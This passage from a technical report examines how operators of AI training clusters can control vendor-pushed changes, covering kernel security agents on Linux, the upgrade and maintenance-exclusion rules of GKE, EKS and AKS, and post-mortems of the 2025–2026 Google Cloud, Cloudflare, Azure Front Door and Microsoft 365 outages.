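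Other companies broadly agree that products still need some kernel code. Sophos has argued that kernel drivers provide functions that users expect from a modern security product. Weston, who had reason to promote Microsoft's alternative, said in 2025 that vendors would still need kernel access in the short and medium term, partly because the platform did not yet cover network functions. Moving the rest of the code out of the kernel is slow. Anscombe, of the security company ESET, told Cybersecurity Dive that vendors have had to review decades' worth of code.

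CrowdStrike's argument is stronger for decisions that must be made inside the kernel the moment a program acts than for content that changes several times a day. Defender has kernel drivers too, but Microsoft keeps its daily definitions out of them. CrowdStrike has not said which parts of Falcon will move in 2027, so it is too early to tell whether a mistake in a content file could still crash Windows.

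A feature called quick machine recovery should make Windows machines easier to repair. A machine that keeps crashing can now start a recovery system, connect to Windows Update and fetch a fix. Weston said the feature could have deleted CrowdStrike's faulty file in 2024. It also gives a vendor another way to change a machine. Microsoft turns it on by default in the Home edition of Windows 11 and leaves the choice to administrators in the Pro and Enterprise editions.

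### Security agents on Linux

Clusters that train or serve AI models mostly run Linux, where security agents run code in the kernel in two main ways. One is a kernel module, which becomes part of the running kernel and has all its privileges, much like a Windows driver. The other is eBPF, which lets the agent give the kernel a small program to run at certain events, such as when someone opens a file. The kernel's verifier first checks the paths the program could take, and rejects it if it might read memory it shouldn't or never finish.

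An eBPF program should therefore be much less likely than a module to crash a machine. LWN, a Linux news site, suggested in 2024 that this design might explain why CrowdStrike's Linux sensor did not break that July, but this is weak evidence for eBPF because the faulty file was only for Windows. An LWN reader, k3ninho (2024), replied in *Crowdstrike did happen to Linux* that Debian and Rocky Linux machines running Falcon had become unbootable a few months earlier.

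The Rocky Linux crashes came from eBPF itself. Rocky is a free system closely based on Red Hat Enterprise Linux (RHEL), and Red Hat documents the same fault in RHEL 9.4. An eBPF program could cause a kernel panic, Linux's equivalent of the Windows crash screen, on kernels from version 5.14.0-410 onward. Red Hat's example is a machine that crashed less than eight minutes after starting, while running a Falcon process. Red Hat's Japanese page on the crash lists the functions the kernel was executing, and they belong to the verifier, so the kernel crashed while checking the program, before running any of it.

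Here the operator's own kernel upgrade triggered the crash, so the operator could have caught it by upgrading a few machines first. Operators could also go back to the old kernel, which still started, according to users in *Crowdstrike - freezing RockyLinux After 9.4 upgrade*, a thread on the Rocky Linux forum. They could then switch Falcon from eBPF to its kernel module and start the new kernel safely, although one user found that Falcon then ran with reduced functionality. Another user pointed to a Red Hat update that would fix the kernel.

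The Debian case is less clear. Users reported kernel panics after 20 April 2024 on Debian's new 6.1.0-20 kernel. One wrote that all the machines at work ran Falcon, which would explain why a computer at home had no trouble. Blank (2024), in *Bug#1069642*, closed the report for Debian and told users to ask CrowdStrike for its kernel module's source code. Damian (2024), in *Bug#1069642*, had reported the same problem with a different crash trace, in functions that the kernel calls for security checks. A security module could plausibly interfere there, but the messages do not show what the fault was.

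Support records link later crashes to Falcon's module more directly. Simpson (2025), in *Kernel Panics Caused by CrowdStrike Falcon Sensor on Rocky Linux*, traces panics on production servers to memory corruption by the module. The panics occurred while the servers were running containers, which AI clusters use heavily. Red Hat's *System crashed with message 'kernel BUG at mm/vmalloc.c:2488!'* links another crash to the same module. In a similar case, Red Hat notes that it does not supply the module, sends customers to the vendor, and suggests blocking the module to see whether the crashes stop. Broadcom's *Kernel Panic After Upgrade of the Linux Kernel to RHEL 9.7* warns that updating the module of its Symantec product can also crash a machine.

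When an eBPF program fails, the machine often keeps running with less protection. Broadcom's *Carbon Black Cloud Linux Sensor reporting 'Error (Contact support)' on RHEL 9.8* describes a security agent that showed an error or went into bypass mode because its eBPF program would not load on some newer kernels. This is better for a training run than a crash, but an operator that watches only for crashes could miss the failure.

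Pinning the agent can cause the same kind of unnoticed failure. Changes to the verifier in RHEL 9.6 and RHEL 10 stopped Falcon sensors older than 7.23 from isolating a machine from the network, according to Red Hat's *Falcon Sensor pre-7.23 Fails Network Containment on RHEL9.6 and RHEL10*. An operator that held the sensor at 7.22 and upgraded the kernel would have lost this function, and might have found out only during an attack. It is safer to test the kernel and the agent together and upgrade them at the same time.

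All of these are records of failures, so they don't show how often agents crash Linux machines. They do show that eBPF reduces the danger but doesn't eliminate it.

### Running sensitive machines without an agent

An operator can avoid these problems on the most sensitive machines in a cluster by running no third-party agent on them. No security vendor can then push content to those machines or crash them with a faulty module.

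The operator gives up a lot of detection in return. An agent such as Defender records which programs run, which files they create and what they do on the network. Without those records, network equipment might show that a node had sent 50 gigabytes to an unfamiliar address, but staff could not easily tell which program sent it or which account started that program. The operator also loses the agent's ability to block a suspicious program as it starts.

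An operator can replace part of what a security vendor provides. Linux's built-in audit system can record program starts and file access, and the operator can send those records to a separate server where an intruder on the node cannot erase them. The operator can also build an open-source eBPF monitor and pin its version as with any other package, although the monitor could run into the same verifier bugs that Falcon did. A firewall outside the node can cut the node off from the network. The vendor's research into new attacks and the people who investigate alerts around the clock are harder to replace.

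This trade makes more sense for nodes that behave predictably. Simple rules can pick out unusual activity on a training node that runs one fixed set of programs, allows no interactive logins and contacts only a few addresses. A login node is much harder to monitor that way because researchers run whatever they like on it, so a commercial agent is worth more there.

Operators also have options between a fully managed agent and none. An operator could keep the agent but pin both its code and its content, changing them only when rebuilding the node's software. The agent would then miss newer attack patterns until the next rebuild. Microsoft is previewing a Defender feature called Selective Response Actions, which lets customers control how high-impact security operations apply to their most sensitive machines.

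## Which upgrades of managed Kubernetes can a customer refuse?

An operator that removes the security agent from its nodes may still depend on a vendor for the software that assigns work to those nodes. On many clusters that software is Kubernetes, an open-source system that starts programs on a group of machines and restarts them on another machine if theirs fails. It runs programs in pods, each holding one or more containers.

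A Kubernetes cluster has a control plane and nodes. The control plane stores a record of what should be running and decides which node runs each pod. The kubelet, a program on each node, receives instructions from the control plane's API server and starts the pods. If the control plane goes down, pods that are already running usually keep running, but nobody can start new ones and Kubernetes can't replace those that fail.

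In managed Kubernetes, a cloud provider runs the control plane on machines that the customer cannot log in to. The nodes are usually virtual machines in the customer's account, and the customer can maintain them itself or leave some of that work to the provider. Google's GKE, Amazon's EKS and Microsoft's AKS all divide the work this way. They limit how long a customer can delay control plane upgrades and usually give the customer more control over node upgrades.

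Kubernetes 1.35.2 is patch 2 of minor version 1.35. Patches fix bugs and security holes. Minor versions, which the Kubernetes project releases about every four months, add features and sometimes remove interfaces that older programs use.

### What GKE customers can postpone

GKE installs new patches as often as every week and new minor versions about three times a year. Google Cloud tells customers that control-plane upgrades "can't be disabled", citing the security of its infrastructure. Customers can only influence when the upgrades happen.

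Customers of Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE) can set recurring maintenance windows, when GKE may upgrade a cluster, and one-off maintenance exclusions, when it may not. Google Cloud offers three scopes of exclusion for a whole cluster.

| Scope of exclusion | Control-plane patches | Control-plane minor upgrades | Node upgrades | Longest duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No upgrades | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | 90 days |
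| No minor upgrades | Allowed | Blocked | Patches only | Until end of support |
| No minor or node upgrades | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked | Until end of support |

Only exclusions with the "no upgrades" scope hold back control-plane patches, and they have the tightest limits. A cluster can have at most three of them, and together they must leave at least 48 hours open for upgrades in any 92-day period. An earlier version of Google Cloud's upgrade guide gave their maximum length as 30 days. The limit is now two months longer, but Google could shorten it.

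The other two scopes can last until Google stops supporting the cluster's minor version. Google supports each version for 14 months after it reaches the Regular release channel, and for about 10 more if the cluster is in the Extended channel. A customer can set the exclusion to follow the end-of-support date, so that its end date moves back after each minor upgrade.

A customer can also exclude a single node pool (a group of nodes with the same configuration) from upgrades and let GKE upgrade the rest. Autopilot, the GKE mode in which Google manages the nodes, supports exclusions for the whole cluster but not for single node pools.

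If a cluster is several minor versions behind when its maintenance exclusion ends, GKE upgrades it by about one minor version a month until it is up to date.

### Changes that ignore an exclusion

GKE upgrades a cluster when its version reaches the end of support, no matter how the customer has turned off node upgrades, according to Google Cloud's *Use release channels*. In an emergency, a customer can delay the upgrade for up to 90 days after that deadline with a "no upgrades" exclusion. Google advises against this because unsupported versions get no security patches.

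Google also reserves the right to override maintenance exclusions to patch critical security vulnerabilities, and an operator can't know in advance whether a serious flaw will lead Google to do so.

Exclusions don't block most control-plane repairs either. GKE may restart a control plane or move it to larger machines, and customers cannot turn these repairs off, because a cluster that needs one may stop working without it. Some clusters store their state in Spanner, a Google database that Google maintains regardless of exclusions. The database stays available during maintenance because Google keeps several copies. GKE may also upgrade a cluster that keeps switching between running and failing.

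An exclusion applies only to GKE. It doesn't stop Google from maintaining the physical host beneath a node, or stop services such as Cloud Deploy from installing applications on the cluster.

Exclusions also freeze the versions of existing nodes only. If the control plane has moved to a later patch, node pools that GKE creates automatically may start on that patch. An operator that adds capacity halfway through a job could therefore end up with nodes on two versions in the same cluster.

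### A 100-day training run on GKE

Suppose an operator starts a training run on 7 December 2026 and expects it to finish on 17 March 2027. The job uses a fixed set of GPU nodes and saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's state, every hour. If any node restarts, the whole job stops and resumes from the last checkpoint, so each restart wastes up to an hour of work on every node.

A "no upgrades" exclusion ends after 90 days, so it can't cover the whole run on its own. A "no minor or node upgrades" exclusion can, but only if the cluster's version stays in support. The dates below come from *Google Kubernetes Engine* on endoflife.date, a volunteer-run site, and match Google's 14-month rule.

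| Version at the start | End of standard support | Consequence for the run |
|---|---|---|
| 1.34 | 25 January 2027 | GKE upgrades the cluster from day 49, which restarts its nodes |
| 1.35 | 11 April 2027 | Support outlasts the run by 25 days |
| 1.36 | 9 August 2027 | Support outlasts the run by 145 days |

Version 1.36 is the safest of the three, because a run on 1.35 that took a month longer than planned would run into the deadline. An operator that has to stay on 1.34 could move the cluster to the Extended channel before January.

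With the "no minor or node upgrades" exclusion in place, the control plane could still receive a patch every week, or about 14 over the 100-day run. The operator can block most of these by adding "no upgrades" exclusions. One for the first 90 days and another for the last eight, with a 48-hour gap between them, would satisfy Google's rule and block patches on all but two days. During the gap, the original exclusion would still block node upgrades.

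| Change | Can it still happen during the run? | Does it restart nodes? |
|---|---|---|
| Node upgrade | Only at end of support or in a security override | Yes |
| Control-plane patch | Yes, in the 48-hour gap or in a security override | No |
| Control-plane repair | Yes | No |
| Maintenance of the state database | Yes | No |
| Automatic repair of a faulty node | Yes, unless the operator turns it off | Yes, the faulty one |
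| Operator's own configuration change | Yes, though some changes wait for the exclusion to end | Often |
| Maintenance of the physical host | Yes | It can, because GPU nodes cannot move to another host while running |

A regional cluster has several copies of the control plane, so the API server stays available when one restarts. A zonal cluster has only one, so nobody can start new pods during the minutes it takes to restart. A training job that is already running would continue, but if one of its pods failed, the replacement would have to wait for the control plane to return.

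GKE also recreates nodes when operators rotate the control plane's credentials or change certain network settings. It delays this until the maintenance exclusion ends, but some other changes recreate nodes immediately, so it is safer to settle the configuration before the run starts.

A pod disruption budget, which limits how many of a job's pods may be down at once, can slow an upgrade that reaches the nodes. GKE respects the budget for up to 60 minutes, then removes the pods anyway. That should be enough time to save a checkpoint, but the budget won't protect a node for the rest of the run. An upgrade that replaces nodes a few at a time could stop the job once per batch, so the operator might lose less time by pausing the job, upgrading every node and resuming.

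### Rings for clusters

GKE's release channels determine how early a cluster gets each version. Clusters join the Regular channel by default. Customers who want new versions sooner can choose Rapid, and those who prefer versions that have been in use longer can choose Stable.

A customer with several clusters can also arrange them in rings. Google calls this rollout sequencing. DoiT, a cloud consultancy, describes a typical sequence that goes from development to test to production clusters, with a soak time (Google's term for bake time) between them. A newer version of the feature, still in preview, can upgrade a small part of production before the rest. Since March 2026, customers have also been able to set a minimum interval between automatic upgrades, according to Google Cloud (2026).

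If an upgrade causes trouble in a test cluster, Google suggests adding an exclusion to postpone it in other clusters. Someone has to notice the fault and act before the soak time runs out, as with CrowdStrike's delay settings.

Rollout sequencing is little help to an operator with only one large training cluster. GKE can upgrade that cluster's node pools one at a time, but they all share a control plane, so a faulty control-plane upgrade affects the whole cluster. The operator would need a small second cluster as a canary, ideally with the same GPUs, drivers and add-ons.

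Google has made minor upgrades easier to reverse. For upgrades to version 1.33 or later, GKE first installs the new control-plane programs but has them emulate the old version, so nothing in the cluster can start to depend on new features. During this trial period, called the soak time, the customer can go back to the old version. *Introducing two-step control plane minor upgrades with rollback safety* shows a cluster returning from 1.33.3 to 1.32.8. If the customer does nothing, GKE turns on the new version's features when the soak time ends, and the customer can no longer go back. GKE installs patches in a single step, with no soak time. Amazon applies the same two-step principle when it releases new data formats.

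Before an upgrade, GKE shows customers the target version, anything blocking the upgrade and the end-of-support date. Customers can also opt in to notifications about scheduled minor upgrades. Google Cloud keeps a history of recent upgrades, including whether each one started automatically.

### A control-plane upgrade that broke new nodes

One company's post-mortem, *GKE Auto-Upgrade Failure*, describes a 15-hour incident on 14 September 2025. Google upgraded the company's control plane from version 1.32 to 1.33.2, although the company had turned off automatic upgrades for its node pools. The existing nodes kept working, but new ones could not start properly. The programs that provide network connections, name lookups and storage on each node crashed or timed out.

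The company ran its background jobs on spot instances, which are cheap virtual machines that the provider can take back at short notice. Whenever the provider took one back, its replacement could not join the cluster, so capacity steadily shrank. Background jobs, reports and order processing stopped. Public interfaces stayed up on the old nodes but could not expand to handle more traffic.

Staff restarted pods and nodes, rolled back the nodes' version and tried to recreate a node pool. None of this worked, so they built a new cluster and moved everything to it. The new cluster also ran version 1.33, which suggests the fault lay in how the old cluster was upgraded. The company listed the forced upgrade and corrupted node initialization among the primary causes.

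The upgrade was more likely a routine minor one than the result of a deadline for retiring version 1.32, the cause given in the post-mortem. The Kubernetes project released 1.32 on 11 December 2024, according to AWS's *Understand the Kubernetes version lifecycle on EKS*, so Google's fourteen months of support could not have ended before February 2026, after the upgrade took place. If the upgrade was routine, the company could have postponed it by joining a release channel and adding a "no minor upgrades" exclusion. Turning off node upgrades had no effect on the control plane.

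Other customers have made the same mistake. In the Google forum thread *Unintended force GKE cluster Control plane upgrade before EoL*, the user ryotahashimoto was surprised that Google upgraded the control plane of a cluster outside any release channel before its version reached the end of support. One reply recommended the Stable channel with a maintenance exclusion.

A training job on fixed nodes would have kept running during the September failure until a node broke. The job would then have stopped, because the operator could not have added a new node to the cluster.

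### Amazon EKS

AWS supports each Kubernetes minor version for 14 months, then for another 12 months at extra cost. This extended support is on by default. When extended support ends, AWS upgrades the control plane to the oldest version it still supports. The upgrade can happen at any time after the deadline, and AWS sends no notice just before it. If a customer has turned extended support off, the forced upgrade comes a year earlier.

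AWS does not upgrade ordinary nodes on its own initiative. Even managed node groups, which AWS creates, are upgraded only on request. Customers can therefore refuse node upgrades, but in practice they cannot do so forever. The Kubernetes project tests nodes with control planes up to three minor versions newer. If the control plane kept up with new releases, a node that was never upgraded would fall outside that range after a little over a year.

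Control-plane patches are harder to delay on Amazon EKS than on GKE. AWS packages each patch and its settings as a platform version. It automatically upgrades all existing clusters to the latest one in a gradual rollout, according to *View Amazon EKS platform versions for each Kubernetes version*. AWS documents no setting for delaying these upgrades. It released seven platform versions for Kubernetes 1.35 in the 96 days between 18 March and 22 June 2026, so a cluster could have received all seven during a 100-day training run.

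AWS describes these changes as free of interruptions and breaking changes. It catches some problems before release, and discarded five builds for version 1.35, but it also had to disable some platform versions from June 2024 because of stability issues. Customers can see the date and number of each release but learn little about its contents, because AWS describes almost all of them as "security fixes and enhancements".

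Since July 2026, EKS customers have been able to reverse a minor-version upgrade of the control plane within seven days (AWS, 2026). They can go back only one minor version, and they must first roll back their own nodes and any incompatible add-ons. According to AWS's *Roll back a cluster to a previous Kubernetes version*, customers cannot roll back after a forced upgrade at the end of extended support. These customers are the least likely to have tested the new version. Rollback also cannot undo a bad patch, because the cluster receives the latest platform version for the older Kubernetes release.

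EKS also has an Auto Mode, in which AWS replaces the nodes on a schedule. AWS's *Automate cluster infrastructure with EKS Auto Mode* describes how AWS manages the nodes' operating system, networking, storage drivers and GPU plug-ins. In standard EKS, customers manage the versions of many of these add-ons.

AWS terminates an Auto Mode node after at most 21 days. The customer can shorten this limit but not extend it. In a 100-day run, AWS would replace every node at least four times. These replacements are tolerable when many nodes serve copies of the same model, because the others can answer requests while AWS replaces one. They are much more disruptive to a long training job, unless the job can continue when it loses nodes.

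### Azure AKS

AKS supports each minor version for about 12 months, and customers can pay for a second year through long-term support. Automatic upgrades are set to "none" by default, which keeps a cluster on its current Kubernetes version. Even then, Microsoft upgrades clusters that are about to fall four minor versions behind the latest one. For very old clusters with security risks, however, Microsoft says it first contacts the customer and advises an upgrade.

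The "none" setting doesn't stop Microsoft's weekly releases, which affect all clusters, according to Microsoft's *AKS release tracker*. Microsoft says these releases cover control-plane components and system add-ons. The 7 August 2026 release updated monitoring tools, a policy checker and the drivers that connect pods to three kinds of storage (Microsoft, *Release Notes*, 2026). A storage driver could greatly affect a training job that saves its checkpoints through it.

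Customers can choose a weekly maintenance window for these releases and block out certain dates. According to Microsoft's *Use planned maintenance to schedule and control upgrades*, the schedule is best effort, and urgent work may go ahead on blocked dates. A release can take two weeks to reach every region, so an operator with clusters in two regions may see a problem in one before the release reaches the other. The tracker shows the release's progress.

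For upgrades that the customer starts, Microsoft offers Azure Kubernetes Fleet Manager, which upgrades clusters in stages and lets customers add checks between stages.

Every week, Microsoft publishes a new node image, which contains the operating system and tools from which a node starts. Running nodes keep their old image until the customer upgrades it or turns on automatic image upgrades. But any Kubernetes upgrade also installs the latest node image. If a node fails after the upgrade, staff may not know which of the two changes caused the failure.

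A customer who refuses a new image can also lose the ability to add nodes. Microsoft stopped supporting Azure Linux 2.0 in November 2025 and announced that it would remove the images from 31 March 2026. Customers still using them would then be unable to scale their node pools, even though Microsoft had not forced them to upgrade their existing nodes.

AKS can also create nodes on demand through node auto-provisioning. According to Microsoft's *Node image updates for node auto-provisioning (NAP) in Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS)*, these nodes take a new image once their existing one is more than 90 days old, regardless of maintenance windows. If the image was already three weeks old when a training run began, the nodes would reach this limit on about day 69 of the run. A disruption budget might delay their replacement.

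Some configuration changes have become more disruptive too. On Kubernetes 1.37 and later, changing how administrators log in to AKS nodes immediately reinstalls the nodes from their image. Customers can block or schedule this with a Node Disruption Policy, which entered public preview in July, according to Microsoft's *Release Notes* for that month (2026).

AKS customers cannot downgrade the control plane, but they can return a node pool to its earlier Kubernetes version and image, a feature Microsoft made generally available in August 2026. This makes it sensible to upgrade the control plane first, check the cluster and then upgrade the nodes. Customers who turn on automatic cluster upgrades cannot separate these steps, because AKS upgrades the control plane and nodes together.

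### The three services compared

| Test | GKE | EKS | AKS |
|---|---|---|---|
| See a change beforehand | Target versions, support dates and optional notices of minor upgrades | Support dates and a list of platform versions, with little detail | Weekly release notes and a tracker for each region |
| Delay it | Control-plane patches for up to 90 days; minor and node upgrades until end of support | No documented setting for control-plane patches; minor upgrades for up to 26 months after release; ordinary nodes until the customer acts | Weekly releases until the next maintenance window, on a best-effort basis; minor upgrades until the cluster is too far behind |
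| Refuse it | No permanent refusal | Ordinary nodes only | New images for ordinary nodes, until the next Kubernetes upgrade |
| Reverse it | Minor control-plane upgrades during the soak time; node upgrades in progress | Minor control-plane upgrades within seven days, with exceptions; ordinary nodes | Node pools only |

GKE is the best of the three for an operator that wants to freeze the control plane during a training run. EKS protects ordinary nodes better, because AWS doesn't upgrade them even after support ends. On AKS, an operator should check which add-ons its jobs depend on before relying on the "none" setting.

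### Running Kubernetes without a provider

An operator can also run open-source Kubernetes without a managed service, on its own hardware or on rented virtual machines. The Kubernetes software then passes all four tests. Staff can read the changes to the source code, try a new version on a small cluster and keep the old version for as long as they like. Reversing a minor upgrade has also become easier, because open-source Kubernetes includes the emulation that GKE uses from version 1.33 onward, according to daily.dev. On rented machines, the cloud provider still maintains the physical hosts.

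In exchange, the operator takes on the provider's work. It has to run several copies of the control plane so that one broken machine doesn't stop the cluster. It has to back up etcd, the database that usually stores the cluster's state, and practise restoring it. It also has to renew the certificates that components use to identify each other and find versions of the network, storage and GPU add-ons that work together. If the control plane fails at night, the operator's own engineers have to fix it.

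Patching alone takes regular effort. AWS's release list went from version 1.35.2 to 1.35.6 between mid-March and late June 2026. An operator that kept up would have tested and installed four patches on every cluster it ran in about three months.

Nobody forces the operator of a self-managed cluster to upgrade, but the Kubernetes project usually stops releasing security patches for a minor version after about a year. AWS notes that the project discourages people from filing formal vulnerability reports for versions it no longer supports, so an operator might never learn of a vulnerability in its version. EKS customers get security patches for up to 26 months. An operator that insists on a patched control plane may therefore have to change minor versions sooner if it runs Kubernetes itself than if it used EKS, unless it can write the fixes or buy them from another company.

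For the 100-day run, self-management would have fairly little advantage over GKE. It would close the 48-hour gap and prevent repairs or security overrides by Google. But if someone discovered a critical vulnerability on day 50, the operator would have to decide whether to interrupt the run and install the fix itself. The benefit is greater for an operator that wants to test every control-plane patch before it reaches production, which none of the three services fully allows.

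## What happens when a cloud provider changes its own global systems?

An operator that runs its own Kubernetes on rented machines avoids forced cluster upgrades, but it still depends on systems that the cloud provider shares among all its customers. These systems check logins, enforce quotas (limits on how much of a service each customer may use), route traffic from the internet and store configuration. Because the systems are shared, customers cannot pin them to a version or delay, refuse or reverse a change. They usually cannot see a change beforehand either.

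Providers divide these systems into regions to contain faults. A change that reaches every region at once gets around that division.

| Date | System | What triggered the outage | How the faulty change spread | Main impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | Google Cloud | Policy data with blank fields | Worldwide within seconds | About 3 hours |
| 9 October 2025 | Azure Front Door | Customer configuration data | In stages, until engineers bypassed the checks | Parts of Europe and Africa |
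| 29 October 2025 | Azure Front Door | Customer configuration data | In stages, over minutes | Nearly 9 hours |
| 18 November 2025 | Cloudflare | An oversized data file | To the whole network, without stages | About 3 hours |
| 5 December 2025 | Cloudflare | A changed setting | To the whole network within seconds | 25 minutes |
| 12 November 2026 | Microsoft 365 | Heavy load on code from July | In stages, over several weeks | Nearly 24 hours |

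In the Google outage and both Cloudflare outages, the company released data or settings without the staging it applied to code, as CrowdStrike did with its channel file in July 2024. The two Azure Front Door outages and the Microsoft 365 outage did not follow this pattern.

### Google Cloud: the same blank fields in every region

Customers' programs send requests to Google Cloud through its APIs. A Google system called Service Control checks whether each request is authorised and within the customer's quota. Every region has its own copy of Service Control and policy database. Because quotas apply worldwide, Google copies policy data between these databases almost instantly.

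Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reprints Google's full incident report. On 29 May 2025 Google added a quota check to Service Control and released it region by region. The new code would run only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the rollout, so the staged release never tested the code that later failed.

At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with unintended blank fields entered the databases, and within seconds every region had a copy. The new code tried to use a null pointer, which is a pointer to nothing. It had no error handling, so Service Control crashed, restarted, read the same policy and crashed again. Google believes that a feature flag would have caught the fault, because engineers could have turned the check on for internal projects first.

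The new code had an emergency off switch. Engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes, had the switch ready after about 25 and finished applying it after 40. Smaller regions then began to recover, but the large us-central1 region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes because its copies of Service Control had all restarted together and overloaded the database they depended on.

Engineers usually prevent such a rush with randomised exponential backoff, which Service Control lacked. After each failed attempt, a program waits a random time before retrying, and the longest possible wait doubles with every failure. If 10,000 programs restart in the same second without backoff, the database receives 10,000 requests in that second. If each program waits a random time of up to 64 seconds, the database receives about 156 requests per second.

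Google's public status page was also down, so Google posted its first notice about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers lost their own monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud.

The outage affected customers very differently, and companies whose products constantly called Google's APIs were much more exposed than those that mainly used machines already running. Google's first summary, preserved in Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), lists many affected products but notes that existing streaming and infrastructure resources, such as running virtual machines, were not affected. Converlens (2025), an online software service, reported that its application servers and databases kept running. Confluent (2025), which runs data-streaming services on Google Cloud, warned customers of failures when creating new resources and intermittent failures in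 reading and writing data. GitLab's *Incident Review* (2025) records complete outages or severe degradation of several services over 2 hours and 56 minutes.

Using several regions would not have helped, because every region had the same policy. Using a second company might not have helped either. BTW Media points out that Cloudflare's storage service, Workers KV, relied partly on Google Cloud, so the outage also disrupted Cloudflare products such as its login service.

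### Cloudflare: two outages in 17 days

Cloudflare's network stands between websites and their visitors, delivering pages and filtering out attacks. One of its products uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a person or a bot. The model reads a "feature file", which lists the traits it should consider. Cloudflare refreshes this file every few minutes and sends it to all its machines so that the model can keep up with new bots.

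Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, explains how the file grew too large. At 11:05 UTC engineers changed the permissions on a database so that users could see the details of more tables. The query that built the feature file asked for a table's columns without specifying a database, so after the change it also returned matching columns from a second database, which more than doubled the number of rows. The software that handled traffic normally used about 60 features and had reserved memory for 200. The new file contained more than 200, and the software failed with an unhandled error.

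Cloudflare was making the permission change gradually, but this did not protect its customers, because each result of the query went to the whole network. The query ran every five minutes and produced a good or a bad file depending on which part of the database it ran on, so traffic failed, recovered and failed again. The engineers at first suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, went down at the same time by coincidence. They stopped the bad file at 14:24 and had a good one in place everywhere by 14:30, about three hours after the first errors.

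Some customers were still on an older version of the traffic software, which did not crash but gave every request a bot score of zero. As a result, websites that blocked likely bots turned away real visitors.

The next outage began when Cloudflare's engineers were urgently trying to protect customers from a serious flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites (Cloudflare, 2025). They used the gradual release system to start raising the amount of each request that Cloudflare's firewall could examine from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. Customers did not depend on the tool, so the engineers turned it off through a different system that sends settings to every server within seconds.

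Turning it off meant applying a kill switch, a setting that disables a rule quickly. The older traffic software correctly skipped the rule, then looked for the results the rule would have produced and failed when it found none. The bug had gone unnoticed for years because nobody had used the kill switch on that type of rule before. For 25 minutes, from 08:47 to 09:12 UTC on 5 December, the fault affected customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

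The engineers had staged the change they considered risky but not the one that seemed harmless. Kill switches are hard to stage because they are meant to act everywhere at once. After the November outage, Cloudflare had planned to add more of them. An operator or vendor that relies on a kill switch needs to test it regularly on every kind of rule or feature it might have to disable.

Many companies release settings without staging them. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, this is because staging every configuration file takes a lot of work, and nobody notices the benefit when it succeeds.

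### Azure Front Door: a crash after the checks had passed

Azure Front Door is Microsoft's network for delivering websites and other internet services, with more than 210 locations worldwide. In *Azure Front Door*, Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025) describe three release speeds. New code takes two to three weeks to reach every location. Security data, such as lists of suspicious addresses, goes out daily in stages, with more than 12 hours of bake time (a wait to see whether problems appear). Customers' own settings used to reach every location in 5 to 10 minutes, because customers expect website changes to take effect quickly.

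A protection system released even those settings in stages, sending them to a few locations first and checking for errors and delays before sending them to more. After a successful rollout, it saved the settings as the "last known good" copy, which it could restore automatically if a later change failed.

Both October outages began with customers' configuration changes, which exposed defects in Microsoft's control plane and produced settings that the servers could not handle properly. On 9 October the protection system blocked the bad settings, but engineers then cleaned them up by hand, which bypassed the system and let the settings spread further. The resulting crashes reduced availability by about 6% in Europe and 16% in Africa.

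On 29 October nobody bypassed anything. Each Front Door server has a master process, which loads settings, and worker processes, which handle customers' traffic. When new settings arrive, the sequence is:

1. The master loads them and passes them to the workers.
2. The workers begin using them for new requests.
3. The server reports success, which allows the rollout to continue.
4. The master later frees the memory that held the old settings.

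The fault was in step 4. The master counts how many parts of the program are still using each piece of data, and a bug in this counting crashed the master during the cleanup, after the server had reported success. The bad settings passed every health check, spread worldwide and replaced the last known good copy.

When a master crashed, its workers went down too. It then had to reload hundreds of thousands of customers' settings from scratch, which took about four and a half hours. ThousandEyes (2025), which measures internet services from outside, detected failures from about 15:45 UTC, and InfoQ (2025) reports that the whole disruption lasted nearly nine hours. According to The Stack, at least 20 Azure services had problems, including the management portal, access control and the registry from which machines download container images.

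SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that day that Microsoft had got the portal working by moving it off Front Door, and had temporarily stopped customers from changing their Front Door settings. According to Tiwari and colleagues, that freeze ended on 5 November, so for a week customers could not change how Front Door routed their traffic.

Unlike in July 2024, the data did go through staging, but the stages were too short to catch a fault that appeared after the health check. Microsoft's code releases take two to three weeks, which would have given a delayed crash far more time to show.

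### Microsoft 365: a fault that waited for heavy traffic

The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026 involved code that Microsoft had released slowly, in stages. In July, the company installed a Windows fix on its gateway servers, which connect users to email and many other services. According to Microsoft's preliminary report, quoted in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), the rollout took several weeks and the fix then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

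The fix contained a defect that appeared only under certain loads. Programs use locks to stop two tasks from changing the same data at once. While one task holds a lock, any others that need it must wait. On a server with many processor cores, more tasks can compete for the same lock. Under heavy traffic, tasks on the gateway servers waited so long that the servers stopped responding. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) explains that Microsoft had tested the fix on less powerful machines with fewer cores and a different mix of traffic.

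Higher traffic and reduced capacity exposed the fault on 12 November. About 15 hours before the outage, Microsoft's systems had automatically moved Teams traffic onto the gateway that also serves Exchange Online, the company's email service. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was already out of service because of an unrelated problem the day before. Traffic then peaked during the American working day.

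If a fraction f of the servers is out and total traffic stays the same, each remaining server carries 1 / (1 − f) times its normal load. That is about 1.16 times with 14% out (not counting the extra Teams traffic), twice with half out, and five times with 80% out. Microsoft's systems correctly moved users away from servers that had stopped, but this pushed the remaining servers closer to the same failure. In under two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding. Barriers between regions should have contained the failure, but a separate fault kept them from working.

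A slower rollout would probably not have caught the defect, because a canary group in July received that month's traffic while the rest of the gateway was healthy. Microsoft might have found it by deliberately overloading a few of its newest servers, since the fault depended on load and hardware rather than on time.

The repair was also slower because the change was months old. Microsoft's usual rollback tools did not help, presumably because the recent versions they could restore also contained the July fix. Engineers had no new release to suspect, and they took about three hours to establish that the problem was missing servers rather than increased traffic. Restarted servers failed again as soon as waiting traffic reached them. At 07:20 UTC on 13 November, 15 hours into the outage, engineers began installing an update that restored the code's earlier behavior, and then brought servers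 back in batches.

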